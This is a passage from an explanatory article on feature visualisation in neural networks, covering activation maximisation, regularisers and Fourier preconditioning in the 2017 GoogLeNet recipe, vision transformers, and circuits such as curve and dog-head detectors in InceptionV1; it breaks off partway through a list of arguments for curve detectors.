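# Feature visualisation in image networks and transformers

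## What a feature visualisation is, and how convolutional networks and transformers differ

Feature visualisation is a way to find out what a part of a neural network responds to. A researcher builds an input that makes the part respond strongly, then looks at that input. The technique is part of interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks. It began with networks that process images, where it is easiest to understand.

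A feature visualisation is an image generated to make a chosen part of a network respond strongly, such as one neuron in a network that sorts photographs into categories. The process starts with an image of random noise. An algorithm uses calculus to find how a small change in each pixel would affect the neuron's response, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats this a few thousand times. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) did this for every channel in the main layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, in *Feature Visualization*. For unit 143 of a middle layer, the noise turned into eyes and downward-curving edges, much like the top of a dog's head.

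Such a picture is a clue to what a unit responds to, but it can mislead. When the three researchers had the procedure produce several different images for unit 143, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur. Real photographs were broadly consistent with this. One that activated the unit showed a spoon whose texture and colour resembled a dog's coat.

### Terms

An *activation* is the number that a neuron outputs for a given input. In GoogLeNet, a neuron takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before it, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. Unit 143 outputs a large number for a close-up of dog fur.

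Neurons in an image network sit on a grid that corresponds to positions in the picture, with many neurons at each position. A *channel* is a set of neurons that apply the same detector, one at each position, and its activations form a map. If a dog is in the top left of the photograph, the high values of a fur channel are in the top left of its map. A *unit* is the single neuron or whole channel that the researcher visualises. Most of the published visualisations of GoogLeNet are of channels.

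A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as fur or a curve at a certain angle. A single neuron or a combination of neurons may represent a feature. If each neuron in a layer is one axis of a space, the layer's activations for an image are a point in that space, and a weighted mix of neurons is a *direction* in it. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron and optimised for the sum, they got a black-and-white mosaic. They found that random directions often gave interpretable images too, though less often than single neurons did. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed that features, understood as directions, are the fundamental unit of neural networks, a claim they labelled speculative.

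A *top-activating example* is the real image in a dataset that activates a unit most. For the curve detectors in one of GoogLeNet's early layers, these are photographs containing a curve at one particular angle. Collecting such photographs is simpler than optimising an image, and the first paper on the optimisation method considered doing so, but photographs also contain much that is unrelated to the unit's activation. Someone has to decide how many photographs to keep, what they have in common, and which part of each one mattered. In an optimised image, everything is there because it raised the activation. However, photographs show how the unit behaves on ordinary inputs, including moderate activations that optimisation never aims for.

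Some units, called *polysemantic*, respond to several unrelated things. Unit 55 of GoogLeNet's layer 4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its optimised images show whiskers and shiny bodywork rather than some subtle property that cats and cars might share.

*Superposition* is one explanation of how such units arise. The network stores more features than it has dimensions by spreading each over many units. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4c that detects cars and little else, responding to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This is possible because an n-dimensional space has only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are nearly so. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers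 can distinguish them by the pattern across neurons. When features are stored this way, an image optimised for one neuron shows a jumble, even if each underlying feature is clear.

### The formula

Write f(x) for the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives the image x. The image to find is

x* = argmax f(x)

that is, the x for which f is largest. The search starts from noise and repeats the step

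x ← x + η ∇f(x)

where ∇f(x) lists, for every pixel and colour, how fast the activation rises as that value rises, and η is a small step size. The weights, which are the numbers the network learned in training, stay fixed throughout. Only the pixels change. Training works the other way round, with fixed images and changing weights. To visualise a channel, f adds up the activations over the whole map. For a direction v it is the dot product of v with the layer's activations.

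*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the procedure and named it activation maximisation. It fixes the overall size of the image with the condition ‖x‖ = ρ. A unit in the first layer shows why some bound is necessary. Its activation, before any non-linearity, is w·x plus a constant, where w is the unit's weights, so doubling every pixel value doubles w·x and there is no largest value. With the size fixed, the best image is ρw/‖w‖, which is just a picture of the weights, so the method becomes useful only in deeper layers, where no such direct picture exists.

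Erhan and colleagues tested feature visualisation on small networks with three hidden layers, trained either on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or on 12-by-12 patches of natural images. They ran each optimisation from nine different random starts, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels, and gradient steps could easily have stopped on a different local peak each time. They also fed each unit's pattern back into the network and found that it activated mostly that unit. Larger networks can give more varied results. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert obtained images of several kinds of ball from a single GoogLeNet unit by rewarding the images for differing from each other.

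A later survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), states the problem without the size condition, as the plain argmax above. In practice, the plain argmax fails on modern image networks because it produces a *high-frequency pattern*, fine pixel-scale noise that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. Most papers on the subject therefore propose a *regulariser*, a penalty or constraint that keeps the image from becoming noise.

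### Convolutional networks

GoogLeNet is a 22-layer convolutional network that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) and entered in that year's ImageNet competition, where the task was to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They named the general design Inception. Later researchers often call GoogLeNet InceptionV1, and its unit numbers are the same under either name.

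A convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small blocks of weights. A filter might be three positions wide and three high, and it is as deep as the number of channels in the previous layer. The layer uses the filter to compute a weighted sum over one patch of the previous layer, then moves the filter along and repeats the computation with the same weights at every position. Each filter therefore produces one channel and can detect the same pattern anywhere in the image.

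The *stride* is the number of positions the filter moves at each step. A stride of two halves the width and height of the output grid. *Max pooling* also shrinks the grid, by keeping only the largest value in each small window. GoogLeNet uses both. From its third stage on, it consists of Inception modules, each of which runs filters of width 1, 3 and 5 and a pooling step in parallel and stacks the resulting channels.

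All of this makes a neuron's *receptive field*, the region of the input image that can affect it, small at first and then steadily larger. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width as

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × (product of the strides of all layers before l)

where kₗ is the filter or pooling width in layer l and the sum runs over the layers up to the neuron. Each layer widens the field by k − 1 steps, and a step covers more pixels the more striding has gone before. GoogLeNet's first layer has filters of width 7, so r = 7. The pooling layer after it has width 3 and comes after a stride of 2, which adds 2 × 2 = 4 pixels and makes 11. Carrying on through the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list, and always following the widest filter in a module, gives the last column here.

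| Layer | Grid | Channels | Widest receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 7 |
| Second convolution stage | 56 × 56 | 192 | 19 |
| 3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | 59 |
| 3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 91 |
| 4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | 171 |
| 4b | 14 × 14 | 512 | 235 |
| 4e | 14 × 14 | 832 | 427 |
| 5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 715 |

The input image is 224 pixels wide, so no neuron before layer 4b has a receptive field that covers the full width. The field size for each layer is an upper limit, since neurons from narrower filters have smaller fields. Pixels near the centre of a field also affect the neuron more than those at its edge, because more paths connect them to it.

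An image optimised for a channel in layer 3a shows a small motif tiled across the whole frame, because each neuron in the channel covers only a small region and all of them contribute to the sum being optimised. This locality also limits what an early unit can detect, so a neuron in 3a cannot respond to a whole dog that fills the photograph, whatever weights it learns.

### Vision transformers

The transformer was originally designed for text. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied it to images with as few changes as they could. They cut each image into square patches and treated the patches as a language model treats words. Most feature-visualisation work on transformers starts from their model ViT-B/16 ("Base" size, 16-pixel patches).

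An image of 224 × 224 pixels holds 14 × 14 = 196 such patches. Each patch contains 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of the same length. The model adds a position embedding to each vector, which is a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the sequence. It also places one more vector, the *CLS token* (short for "class"), in front of the 196 patch vectors. This token starts out the same for every image. All 197 vectors then pass through 12 blocks. The classifier uses only the final CLS vector, so any information that helps identify the object must reach that vector within those blocks.

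The first of the two parts of each block is *attention*, which moves information between positions. The block multiplies every vector by each of three learned matrices to get a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To update position i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every position j, divides by a constant, and converts the results into weights that add up to one. The update is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. If the query at a patch of ear has much larger dot products with the keys at patches of snout than with other keys, the values from the snout patches make up most of the ear patch's update. Each block of ViT-B/16 does this in 12 parallel *heads*, with queries, keys and values of 64 entries each, for a total of 768 entries across the heads.

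The second part is the *feed-forward layer*, which processes each position separately. A linear map expands the position's vector from 768 entries to 3,072. A non-linearity called GELU (a smooth version of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero) then acts on each entry separately, and a second linear map reduces the vector back to 768 entries.

Each block adds the output of attention to the vector it receives, then adds the output of the feed-forward layer to the result. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. It has 768 entries from the first block to the last, and every part of the network reads from it and writes to it.

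Units carry over to vision transformers fairly directly. Entry number i of a vector, taken at all 196 patches, forms a 14 × 14 map, the same grid as in GoogLeNet's layer 4a, and the sum over that map can serve as f(x). A neuron in layer 4a depends on a region at most 171 pixels wide, but a unit in a vision transformer can depend on the whole image even in the first block, because attention connects every patch to every other. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the distance between the patches that attention connects and found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend across most of the image, while others attend to nearby patches. Locality is built into every layer of a convolutional network, whereas a transformer starts with little more than the division into patches and has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

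### Which part of a transformer to visualise

Choosing what to visualise in GoogLeNet was easy, because each layer is a stack of channels and nearly any channel will do as a starting point. A transformer block has keys, queries, values, the residual stream and the inside of the feed-forward layer. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) applied the same procedure to these parts of ViT-B/16. Keys, queries and values produced high-frequency noise, while the 3,072 numbers inside the feed-forward layer produced recognisable pictures.

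Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the difference to crowding. With only 768 entries to hold a very large number of features, each entry becomes polysemantic, while the wider layer has room to keep features separate. That may well be part of the explanation, but width alone seems unlikely to be all of it, because GoogLeNet's layer 4a has only 512 channels and many of them give readable images. The layers also differ in where they apply a non-linearity. In GoogLeNet's channels and inside the feed-forward layer, a non-linearity acts on each number separately, which may encourage features to line up with individual units. Keys and queries have no such step. Rotating all the keys and queries of one head in the same way leaves every dot product between them unchanged, so nothing in the arithmetic ties a feature to a single entry. Ghiasi and colleagues took their readable images from just after the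 GELU, where the layer is both wide and non-linear, so their comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

Language models use the same kind of blocks, with *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in place of patches, so every part of the network described above has a counterpart. The gradient step has no counterpart, because a token comes from a fixed list and can't be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can. For both images and text, the question is which parts of a transformer yield something a person can read, and why the others do not.

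## The 2017 GoogLeNet recipe for making the images

Plain gradient steps on GoogLeNet produce only noise. *Feature Visualization* uses the same procedure but adds several remedies. Most were already in use by 2017, some in earlier work by Mordvintsev and Olah.

### From 2009 to 2017

Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step so that its norm matched the average norm of the training images. They also tried forcing every pixel to stay between 0 and 1, the range of a real digit image, but got worse results.

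Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the method to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, as far as they knew for the first time. They replaced the fixed size with a penalty and looked for the image x that maximises

S_c(x) − λ‖x‖²

where S_c is the network's score for class c and λ sets how heavily large pixel values count against the image. They started from an image of zeros and added the average training image at the end. Their pictures are recognisable but crowded, with several aspects of the object in one frame.

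A more useful penalty came from work on a different problem. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) took the activations that a photograph produces in some layer and searched for an image that produces the same activations. Many images do, most of them unnatural, so they added a penalty called total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. They pointed out that the comparison of activations in their formula could be replaced with the response of a chosen neuron, which turns their method into feature visualisation with a better regulariser.

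In *Inceptionism*, a June 2015 post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka described turning noise into an image of a banana by optimising it for that class. This worked poorly until they required the image to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. They also ran the procedure on photographs, amplifying whatever already activated a layer, until birds appeared in clouds and pagodas on horizons. Google released the code as *DeepDream* in July 2015, and Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) recall in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that it grew into a small art movement.

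Two techniques in the released notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, mattered more for research than the pictures did. The first is *jitter*: at each step, the code shifts the image by a random offset of up to 32 pixels in each direction, computes the gradient, and shifts the image back. The second is to work at several sizes. The code takes ten steps on a small version of the image, enlarges the result by a factor of 1.4, and repeats this through four sizes, so that each larger version adds finer detail to the shapes already there.

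*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new regularisers meant to be combined, and open-source tools for viewing the features at each layer of a network.

### What to maximise

The formula argmax f(x) leaves the choice of f open. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert list five options.

| Objective | Quantity to maximise | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
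| Neuron | One activation at one position | The unit's pattern, once |
| Channel | The activations of one channel at all positions | The pattern repeated across the frame |
| Layer (DeepDream) | The sum of the squares of all activations in a layer | Whatever the starting image already activates |
| Class score, or *logit* | S_c | Evidence for one class |
| Class probability | The softmax of the scores | One class as against all the others |

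The layer objective behaves differently because it squares each activation. The slope of a² is 2a, so a channel that is twice as active changes the image twice as fast. A cloud that looks slightly like a bird activates the bird channels slightly. The step makes the cloud look more like a bird, so those channels become more active and the next step is larger.

The choice of f can also stall the optimisation. GoogLeNet replaces negative activations with zero, so the gradient is zero for a unit that starts out negative. *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow* (2016), a notebook by Mordvintsev, avoids this by using the activation before negative values are replaced.

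For a whole class, the choice is between the score and the probability. The last step of a classifier, the *softmax*, converts scores to probabilities:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ)

Simonyan and colleagues and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert all got better pictures by maximising a class's score than by maximising its probability, P_c, even though the probability is the network's final output. The usual explanation is that P_c rises either when the class's own score rises or when the other scores fall. Suppose the only classes are "dog" and "wolf" and each has a score of 5, so that each has a probability of one half. Raising the dog score to 8 takes the probability of "dog" to about 95%. Lowering the wolf score to 2 has the same effect, and an image can do that without looking any more like a dog. With 1,000 classes, there are 999 other scores to lower.

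Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the probability, found the results less striking, and took this as confirmation of the usual explanation. This is weak confirmation, because any other problem with the softmax would also have given worse pictures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert raise one such problem, that the softmax may be hard to optimise through. They tried a standard remedy from work on adversarial examples, rewriting the objective in a mathematically equivalent logarithmic form, and saw no improvement. That slightly supports the usual explanation, though they leave the question open.

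### Why plain optimisation returns noise

High-frequency patterns resemble *adversarial examples*, which are photographs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. With enough steps, some of what the unit detects shows up, but the fine pattern dominates the picture. Tuning the step size carefully doesn't help.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say that they do not fully understand the cause, but they attribute much of it to strides and pooling. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains the mechanism. The algorithm computes the pixels' gradient by working backwards through the layers, and each output of a convolution spreads its gradient over the patch of inputs it was computed from. When the filter's width is not a multiple of its stride, these patches overlap unevenly. A filter of width 3 with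 a stride of 2, meaning it moves two pixels at a time, covers every second pixel twice and the others once. In two dimensions these counts multiply, so some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others. GoogLeNet's first layer has width 7 and stride 2, so pixels alternate between four and three contributions along each axis, and receive between 9 and 16 in two dimensions. Several such layers in a row can compound the effect. Even with equal overlap, the gradient can be uneven because the weights themselves can be uneven.

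A row of four pixels, x₁ to x₄, is enough to see what this does to an image. Take the filter [1, −1] with stride 2. It reads the first pair of pixels and then the second, so its outputs are x₁ − x₂ and x₃ − x₄. The gradient of their sum is

(1, −1, 1, −1)

whatever the image looks like. Every step therefore brightens the first and third pixels and darkens the second and fourth, which is a checkerboard in one dimension.

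Now shift the image by one pixel, without letting pixels that leave on one side return on the other. The filter reads x₂ and x₃, its only output is x₂ − x₃, and the gradient is (0, 1, −1, 0). The two gradients add up to

(1, −1, 1, −1) + (0, 1, −1, 0) = (1, 0, 0, −1)

The alternation is gone, and only the two ends still change, however long the row is. If the shift wraps round, as in Google's notebook, the second gradient is (−1, 1, −1, 1) and the sum is zero everywhere.

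The stripes depend on where the filter lands. If the image is already striped, with values h, −h, h and −h, the filter's outputs add up to 4h in the original position and −2h after the shift. Shifting the image randomly at each step therefore strengthens the stripes at some steps and weakens them at others. Fur or an edge activates a unit at nearly every offset, so it builds up over the steps. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah compared DeepDream with and without the shifts and found severe artefacts without them and milder ones with them.

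Max pooling adds less regular noise. Simonyan and colleagues work out that the gradient of a pooling window goes entirely to the input with the largest value. The position of that input varies from window to window, so the noise is scattered instead of striped. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah think this explains the irregular fine patterns they saw alongside the checkerboards.

The small networks of Erhan and colleagues had no strides or pooling, which may be why limiting the image's norm was enough for them.

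### Three families of regulariser

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert order regularisation methods by strength. With no regularisation, the result is noise. At the other extreme, the search covers only real photographs. In between, stronger regularisation makes the images more realistic but makes it harder to tell what in them is due to the unit.

The mildest family penalises high frequencies, meaning rapid changes from one pixel to the next. Total variation, in the form that Mahendran and Vedaldi used, is

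R(x) = Σ [ (x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})² ]^(β/2)

where the sum runs over all pixels and β controls the treatment of sharp changes. Consider a row of pixels that has to get from 0 to 1. With β = 1, a single jump costs 1, and ten steps of 0.1 also cost 1 in total. With β = 2, the jump still costs 1 but the ten small steps cost only 0.1, so the penalty favours a gradual slope. Mahendran and Vedaldi first tried β = 1 and got isolated spikes, because pooling thins out the positions that the network reads and a tall spike with a short outline is cheap. Setting β = 2 removed the spikes and washed out the image.

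All methods that penalise high frequencies have the same trade-off. Blurring the image at each step, for example, also weakens real edges. A bilateral filter, which smooths a picture while preserving edges, is a slight improvement. If a unit detects fine mesh or hair, a frequency penalty may remove the detail that the picture should show.

*Transformation robustness*, the second family, requires the image to keep activating the unit after small random changes. At each step the algorithm shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before it computes the gradient. Even small changes are effective, especially in combination with a penalty on high frequencies. This method might hide a narrower set of patterns, those that work only at one exact position on the pixel grid. Most of those are probably artefacts of the network's strides, but if the network uses some of them on ordinary photographs,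 a picture without them makes the unit look cleaner than it is.

The third family uses a *learned prior*, a second model trained on real images. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator network, which turns a list of numbers into a picture, and optimised the list instead of the pixels. Their images look almost real. Nguyen and colleagues report that the same generator works well for new datasets and somewhat well for networks with a different architecture.

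Another kind of prior estimates how probable an image is. The algorithm can then maximise log p(x) + log p(c | x), the log probability of the image plus the classifier's log probability for class c. By Bayes' rule this equals log p(x | c) plus a constant, so the best image is the most typical member of the class. The prior also makes the softmax probability a sensible target again, because an image that merely suppresses the other 999 classes is improbable as a photograph.

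When the prior is learned from photographs, nobody can say with confidence which parts of the picture come from it. In *Inceptionism*, the images for "dumbbell" all included a muscular arm. They were constrained only by a weak prior on image statistics, so the arm is evidence about the classifier, whose training photographs had perhaps never shown a dumbbell without one. If a generator trained on photographs had produced the same image, the arm could have come from the generator, because its training photographs would also have shown mostly dumbbells with arms.

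Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used transformation robustness for their own images, but no learned prior. They also changed the optimisation in a way that is not obviously a form of regularisation.

### Optimising waves instead of pixels

The change came from *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*. Mordvintsev found that working at several sizes improved the images, but they still contained mostly high frequencies. A smoothness penalty would suppress these while the broad shapes developed, but it would take many more steps. He instead strengthened the low frequencies in the gradient. The notebook splits each gradient into bands, from fine detail to broad shading, rescales every band to the same strength and adds them back together. Ten steps at each of three sizes then gave a smooth image.

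*Feature Visualization* generalises this. Any image is a sum of waves of different widths and directions, and the Fourier transform computes how much of each wave it contains. The algorithm can therefore store one set of numbers z for the waves and compute the pixels from them with a fixed linear map:

x = A z

The map A also scales the waves, so that broad ones, which dominate in photographs, get large multipliers and fine ones get small multipliers. The gradient for z is Aᵀ∇f(x), where Aᵀ is the transpose of A. A plain gradient step on z then changes the pixels as follows:

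x ← x + η A Aᵀ ∇f(x)

Compared with the ordinary step, the only new element is the factor A Aᵀ. In optimisation, this is called *preconditioning*.

In an image of two pixels, the two waves are the sum, in which both pixels move together, and the difference, in which they move in opposite directions. Suppose A leaves the sum unchanged and shrinks the difference to a tenth. An ordinary gradient of (1, 0), which would brighten only the first pixel, is made of a sum part (0.5, 0.5) and a difference part (0.5, −0.5). The factor A Aᵀ shrinks the difference part to a hundredth, so the step becomes (0.505, 0.495). Both pixels brighten by almost the same amount, and the contrast between them grows very slowly.

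The algorithm can still reach every image, because A is invertible and so each image has exactly one z. The unit's activation is the same whether the algorithm stores the image as pixels or as waves, and the gradient for z is zero exactly where the gradient for the pixels is zero. The maxima are therefore the same in both cases. A total-variation penalty moves the maxima because it is part of the function being maximised.

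Preconditioning can change the pictures this much without changing the maxima because f has many local maxima, and a different path can lead to a different one. The algorithm also stops long before it reaches a maximum. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that ordinary gradient steps kept improving the image as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that preconditioning mainly speeds up the optimisation. But with all other regularisers switched off, preconditioning still seemed to reduce the high-frequency patterns, which suggests that it leads to different maxima. They could not decide between the two explanations. They also warn that the methods are hard to compare fairly because each needs its own tuning. They judged only by eye that the new images "seem a lot better".

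The recipe expresses the image in waves because neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated. An optimiser that treats pixels as separate quantities can easily produce combinations that no photograph contains. Expressing the image in waves removes this correlation, because the correlation between a pixel and its neighbour is the same all over the picture.

The Fourier transform does not remove the correlations between colours. Red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together, since a brighter patch usually has more of all three. The three researchers measured these correlations in the training set and used a Cholesky decomposition, a kind of matrix square root, to define three new colour coordinates that are uncorrelated. A step along one of these coordinates changes red, green and blue together in a proportion common in photographs, so the image is less likely to fill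 with garish single-colour speckle.

### The published settings

Unless they noted otherwise, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 steps in this colour-decorrelated Fourier space. They used Adam, a version of gradient ascent that adapts the size of the step for each number separately, with a learning rate of 0.05. Since the numbers here are waves, Adam adjusts its steps wave by wave, where in the ordinary setup it would do so pixel by pixel. At every step the code applied the following changes to the image, in this order, before computing the gradient:

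1. Add 16 pixels of padding, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift the image by up to 16 pixels.
3. Rescale it by a factor drawn at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

The first shift is up to 16 pixels, and the grid in GoogLeNet's fourth group of layers has one position for every 16 pixels of the input, so the shift can take the image through every possible alignment with that grid. The rotations and rescalings are small enough that a dog's head stays upright and about the same size.

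The 2017 recipe takes 2,560 steps, each of which needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Google's 2015 notebook took 40 steps by default and the 2016 notebook 30, with a visually pleasing image as the goal.

### Why not simply look at photographs

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue that optimisation separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely occurs alongside the causes. This makes it worth using even though top-activating examples are far easier to get and can't turn into noise. If the top photographs for a unit all show birds against a blue sky, the unit may respond to birds, to blue, or to a dark shape on a light background, and more photographs of birds will not settle which. Optimisation starts from noise and adds a sky only if sky raises the activation. Similarly, the arm in the dumbbell images grew out of noise because it raised the classifier's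 score. A photograph of an arm holding a dumbbell would not show whether the classifier uses the arm.

Their second reason is flexibility. A researcher can ask how an image would have to change for an additional neuron to respond, or follow how a feature develops as the network trains. A fixed set of photographs may not contain examples that show either.

The causal argument is sound when the unit alone has shaped the image, and every regulariser weakens it a little. A learned prior weakens it most, because a generator trained on photographs brings back the correlations that optimisation was supposed to remove. This is a good reason for the 2017 recipe to rely on small random transformations and a change of coordinates, which contain no information about what objects look like or which ones occur together.

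Even then, we can know that something raises the activation without knowing what the unit does on ordinary images. A single optimised image can also suggest too narrow an interpretation, as the first image of unit 143 did. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not measure which kind of image helps people understand a unit better, but other researchers later tested this.

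## Eyes, curves, fur, webs and scales in InceptionV1

The 2017 method let researchers make a picture for every channel in GoogLeNet's main layers. *Feature Visualization* describes a broad progression from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, later spent thousands of hours studying individual units of the same network, also called InceptionV1. They wanted to know how each layer builds its detectors from those of the previous layer, and whether a label such as "curve detector" accurately describes its unit.

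### From edges to small heads

The OpenAI team sorted the units of the first five layers into families, groups of units that detect small variations of the same thing. These layers (the first convolution, the two convolutions of the second stage, 3a and 3b) have 64, 64, 192, 256 and 480 channels, 1,056 in total. For each unit, the team looked at its optimised image, photographs that activate it, and the weights that connect it to neighbouring layers. Some units later had whole articles written about them, but the team spent only a few minutes on many others. It suspected that some families are real groupings and regarded others as just convenient categories.

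Most units in the first layer detect either a contrast between two colours or an edge at a certain angle. The edge detectors, known as Gabor filters, usually come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. The next layer makes use of this. Suppose that a Gabor filter's weighted sum over a patch is s, and ignore the added constant. The filter outputs max(s, 0) and its twin outputs max(−s, 0), so a later unit that adds the two receives

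max(s, 0) + max(−s, 0) = |s|

This unit responds to the edge whichever side is dark. It also tolerates small shifts in the edge's position because it combines several filters at similar angles.

About a quarter of the units in the third layer detect lines. Others detect tiny curves and corners, and one detects a very small circle. The optimised images for the curve units show short edge segments laid end to end along an arc.

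The first eye detectors appear in layer 3a. The small circle and eye detectors there get their main input from the third layer's curve detectors and its primitive circle detector. A convolution has a small grid of weights for each pair of an earlier and a later channel. A positive weight at one position means that activity in the earlier channel there raises the later unit's activation. To detect a ring from curves, a unit needs positive weights for upward-bulging curves at the top of the grid, downward-bulging curves at the bottom, and the matching curves at the sides. Its activation is then highest when the arcs close into a circle.

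An "eye detector" in layer 3a responds to a shape that eyes have, not specifically to eyes. Its receptive field is at most 59 pixels across, which seldom includes the face around the eye, so a button with a dark centre may well activate it about as strongly.

Layer 3b has oriented fur detectors, which respond to fur that parts like the hair on a person's head. Their input comes from simpler fur units in 3a, weighted so that the strands must converge. A few units in 3b are the first to detect heads, and they respond to very small ones. Others detect the boundaries of objects, partly using units in 3a that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth shading on the other, as happens where a sharp object meets a blurred background. Many units in 3b have no simple description. Some seem to be an early stage in detecting an animal's body part, but they also respond to many other things.

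### A dog head

Four of the layers together contain a *circuit* for dog heads, with units for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Olah and colleagues use the term for a set of units and the weights between them. ImageNet has about a hundred breeds of dog, so training strongly favours units that detect dog heads.

InceptionV1 detects dog heads through two mirrored pathways over three layers, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. Each pathway has negative weights to the other, which sharpens the difference between them. One pair of units detects a head together with a neck, and responds only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. A cruder detector, with positive weights for the parts of a head at every position, would also respond to a jumble of eyes and fur. In the last step, other units add the two pathways and respond to a head facing either way. Their positive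 weights extend from the centre in a different direction for each pathway, so that a left-facing and a right-facing snout end up at the same point. The researchers also found more direct connections that bypass the two pathways.

Editing the network tests this account. In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reports that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector made the network misclassify animals that face right. This is better evidence than a picture because it shows that the rest of the network uses the unit as its label suggests.

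The talk also discusses unit 409 of layer 4b. The photographs that most activate it show dog heads, but a snout detector with a large receptive field could have the same top photographs, and so could a detector for a kind of fur found only on heads. The optimised image contains a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as in a head, which favours the dog-head label.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) found similar evidence in the parallel branches inside each Inception module. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. From 4b to 4e, the branch with 5×5 filters contains mostly animal features. These features largely represent orientations and poses in 4b, and seem to be specific to species in 4d and 4e. This is consistent with the network detecting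 which way an animal faces before identifying the animal. But the autoencoder was trained on only the ten positions with the largest activations in each photograph, which would exaggerate the share of animal features if animals activate InceptionV1 more than other things do.

### Webs and scales

The gallery that accompanies *Feature Visualization* shows every channel from 3a to 5b and captions four channels in each layer from 4a to 5a. No caption mentions webs or scales, though a network trained on ImageNet might well have units for both, since its categories include spider webs and many reptiles. The nearest captions are "snake heads" in 4d and "turtle shells" in 4e, which are based on optimised images and photographs, without any measurement. Anyone who labels another channel in the gallery as a web or scale unit has only its picture as evidence.

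The turtle-shell unit also responds to fretted instruments, perhaps because a shell and a guitar neck both have lines that divide a surface into panels. If so, a label like "panels" would describe the unit better than the name of an animal.

For webs, there is some measured evidence from other networks. A method called Network Dissection uses images in which people have marked where each object or texture is, and compares the marked area with the area where a unit is strongly active. The score is the *intersection over union*:

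IoU = (area in both) / (area in either)

*Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* counts a unit as a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04, and labels a unit that passes for several concepts with the highest-scoring one. This is a low threshold, since two areas of equal size score 0.04 when they share about 8% of their area.

MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, published scores for several networks. In one of the same type as AlexNet, an older and simpler convolutional network, units 6 and 311 of the third convolutional layer are labelled "cobwebbed", with scores of 0.08 and 0.07. Another "cobwebbed" unit, in a network trained on the Places collection of scene photographs, has a score of 0.12, which would mean an overlap of about 21% if the two areas were equal. Unit 176 in a fifth convolutional layer is labelled "scaly", but its score is only 0.02, so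 it fails the test. These scores give modest support for web detectors outside InceptionV1 and no support for that scale unit.

### Seven arguments for curve detectors

The best-tested units in InceptionV1 are the curve detectors in 3b. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different angle. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these units really detect curves, and say the same arguments can be used to test other labels.

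1. Images optimised for these units reliably show curves, which is causal evidence that curves activate them.
2. The ImageNet photographs that activate a unit strongly contain curves at the expected angle. Those that activate it moderately tend to contain flatter curves or curves at a slightly different angle.
3. The units respond as expected to artificial curves that the researchers drew with varying angles, curvatures and backgrounds. Straight lines and sharp corners do not activate them strongly.
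4. When the researchers rotate a photograph that activates one unit, its activation fades and the unit for the next angle takes over. Together the units cover the full circle.
5. The incoming weights amount to a procedure for detecting curves.
6. The units in the next layer that use the curve detectors are ones that should need curves, such as detectors for circles and spirals.
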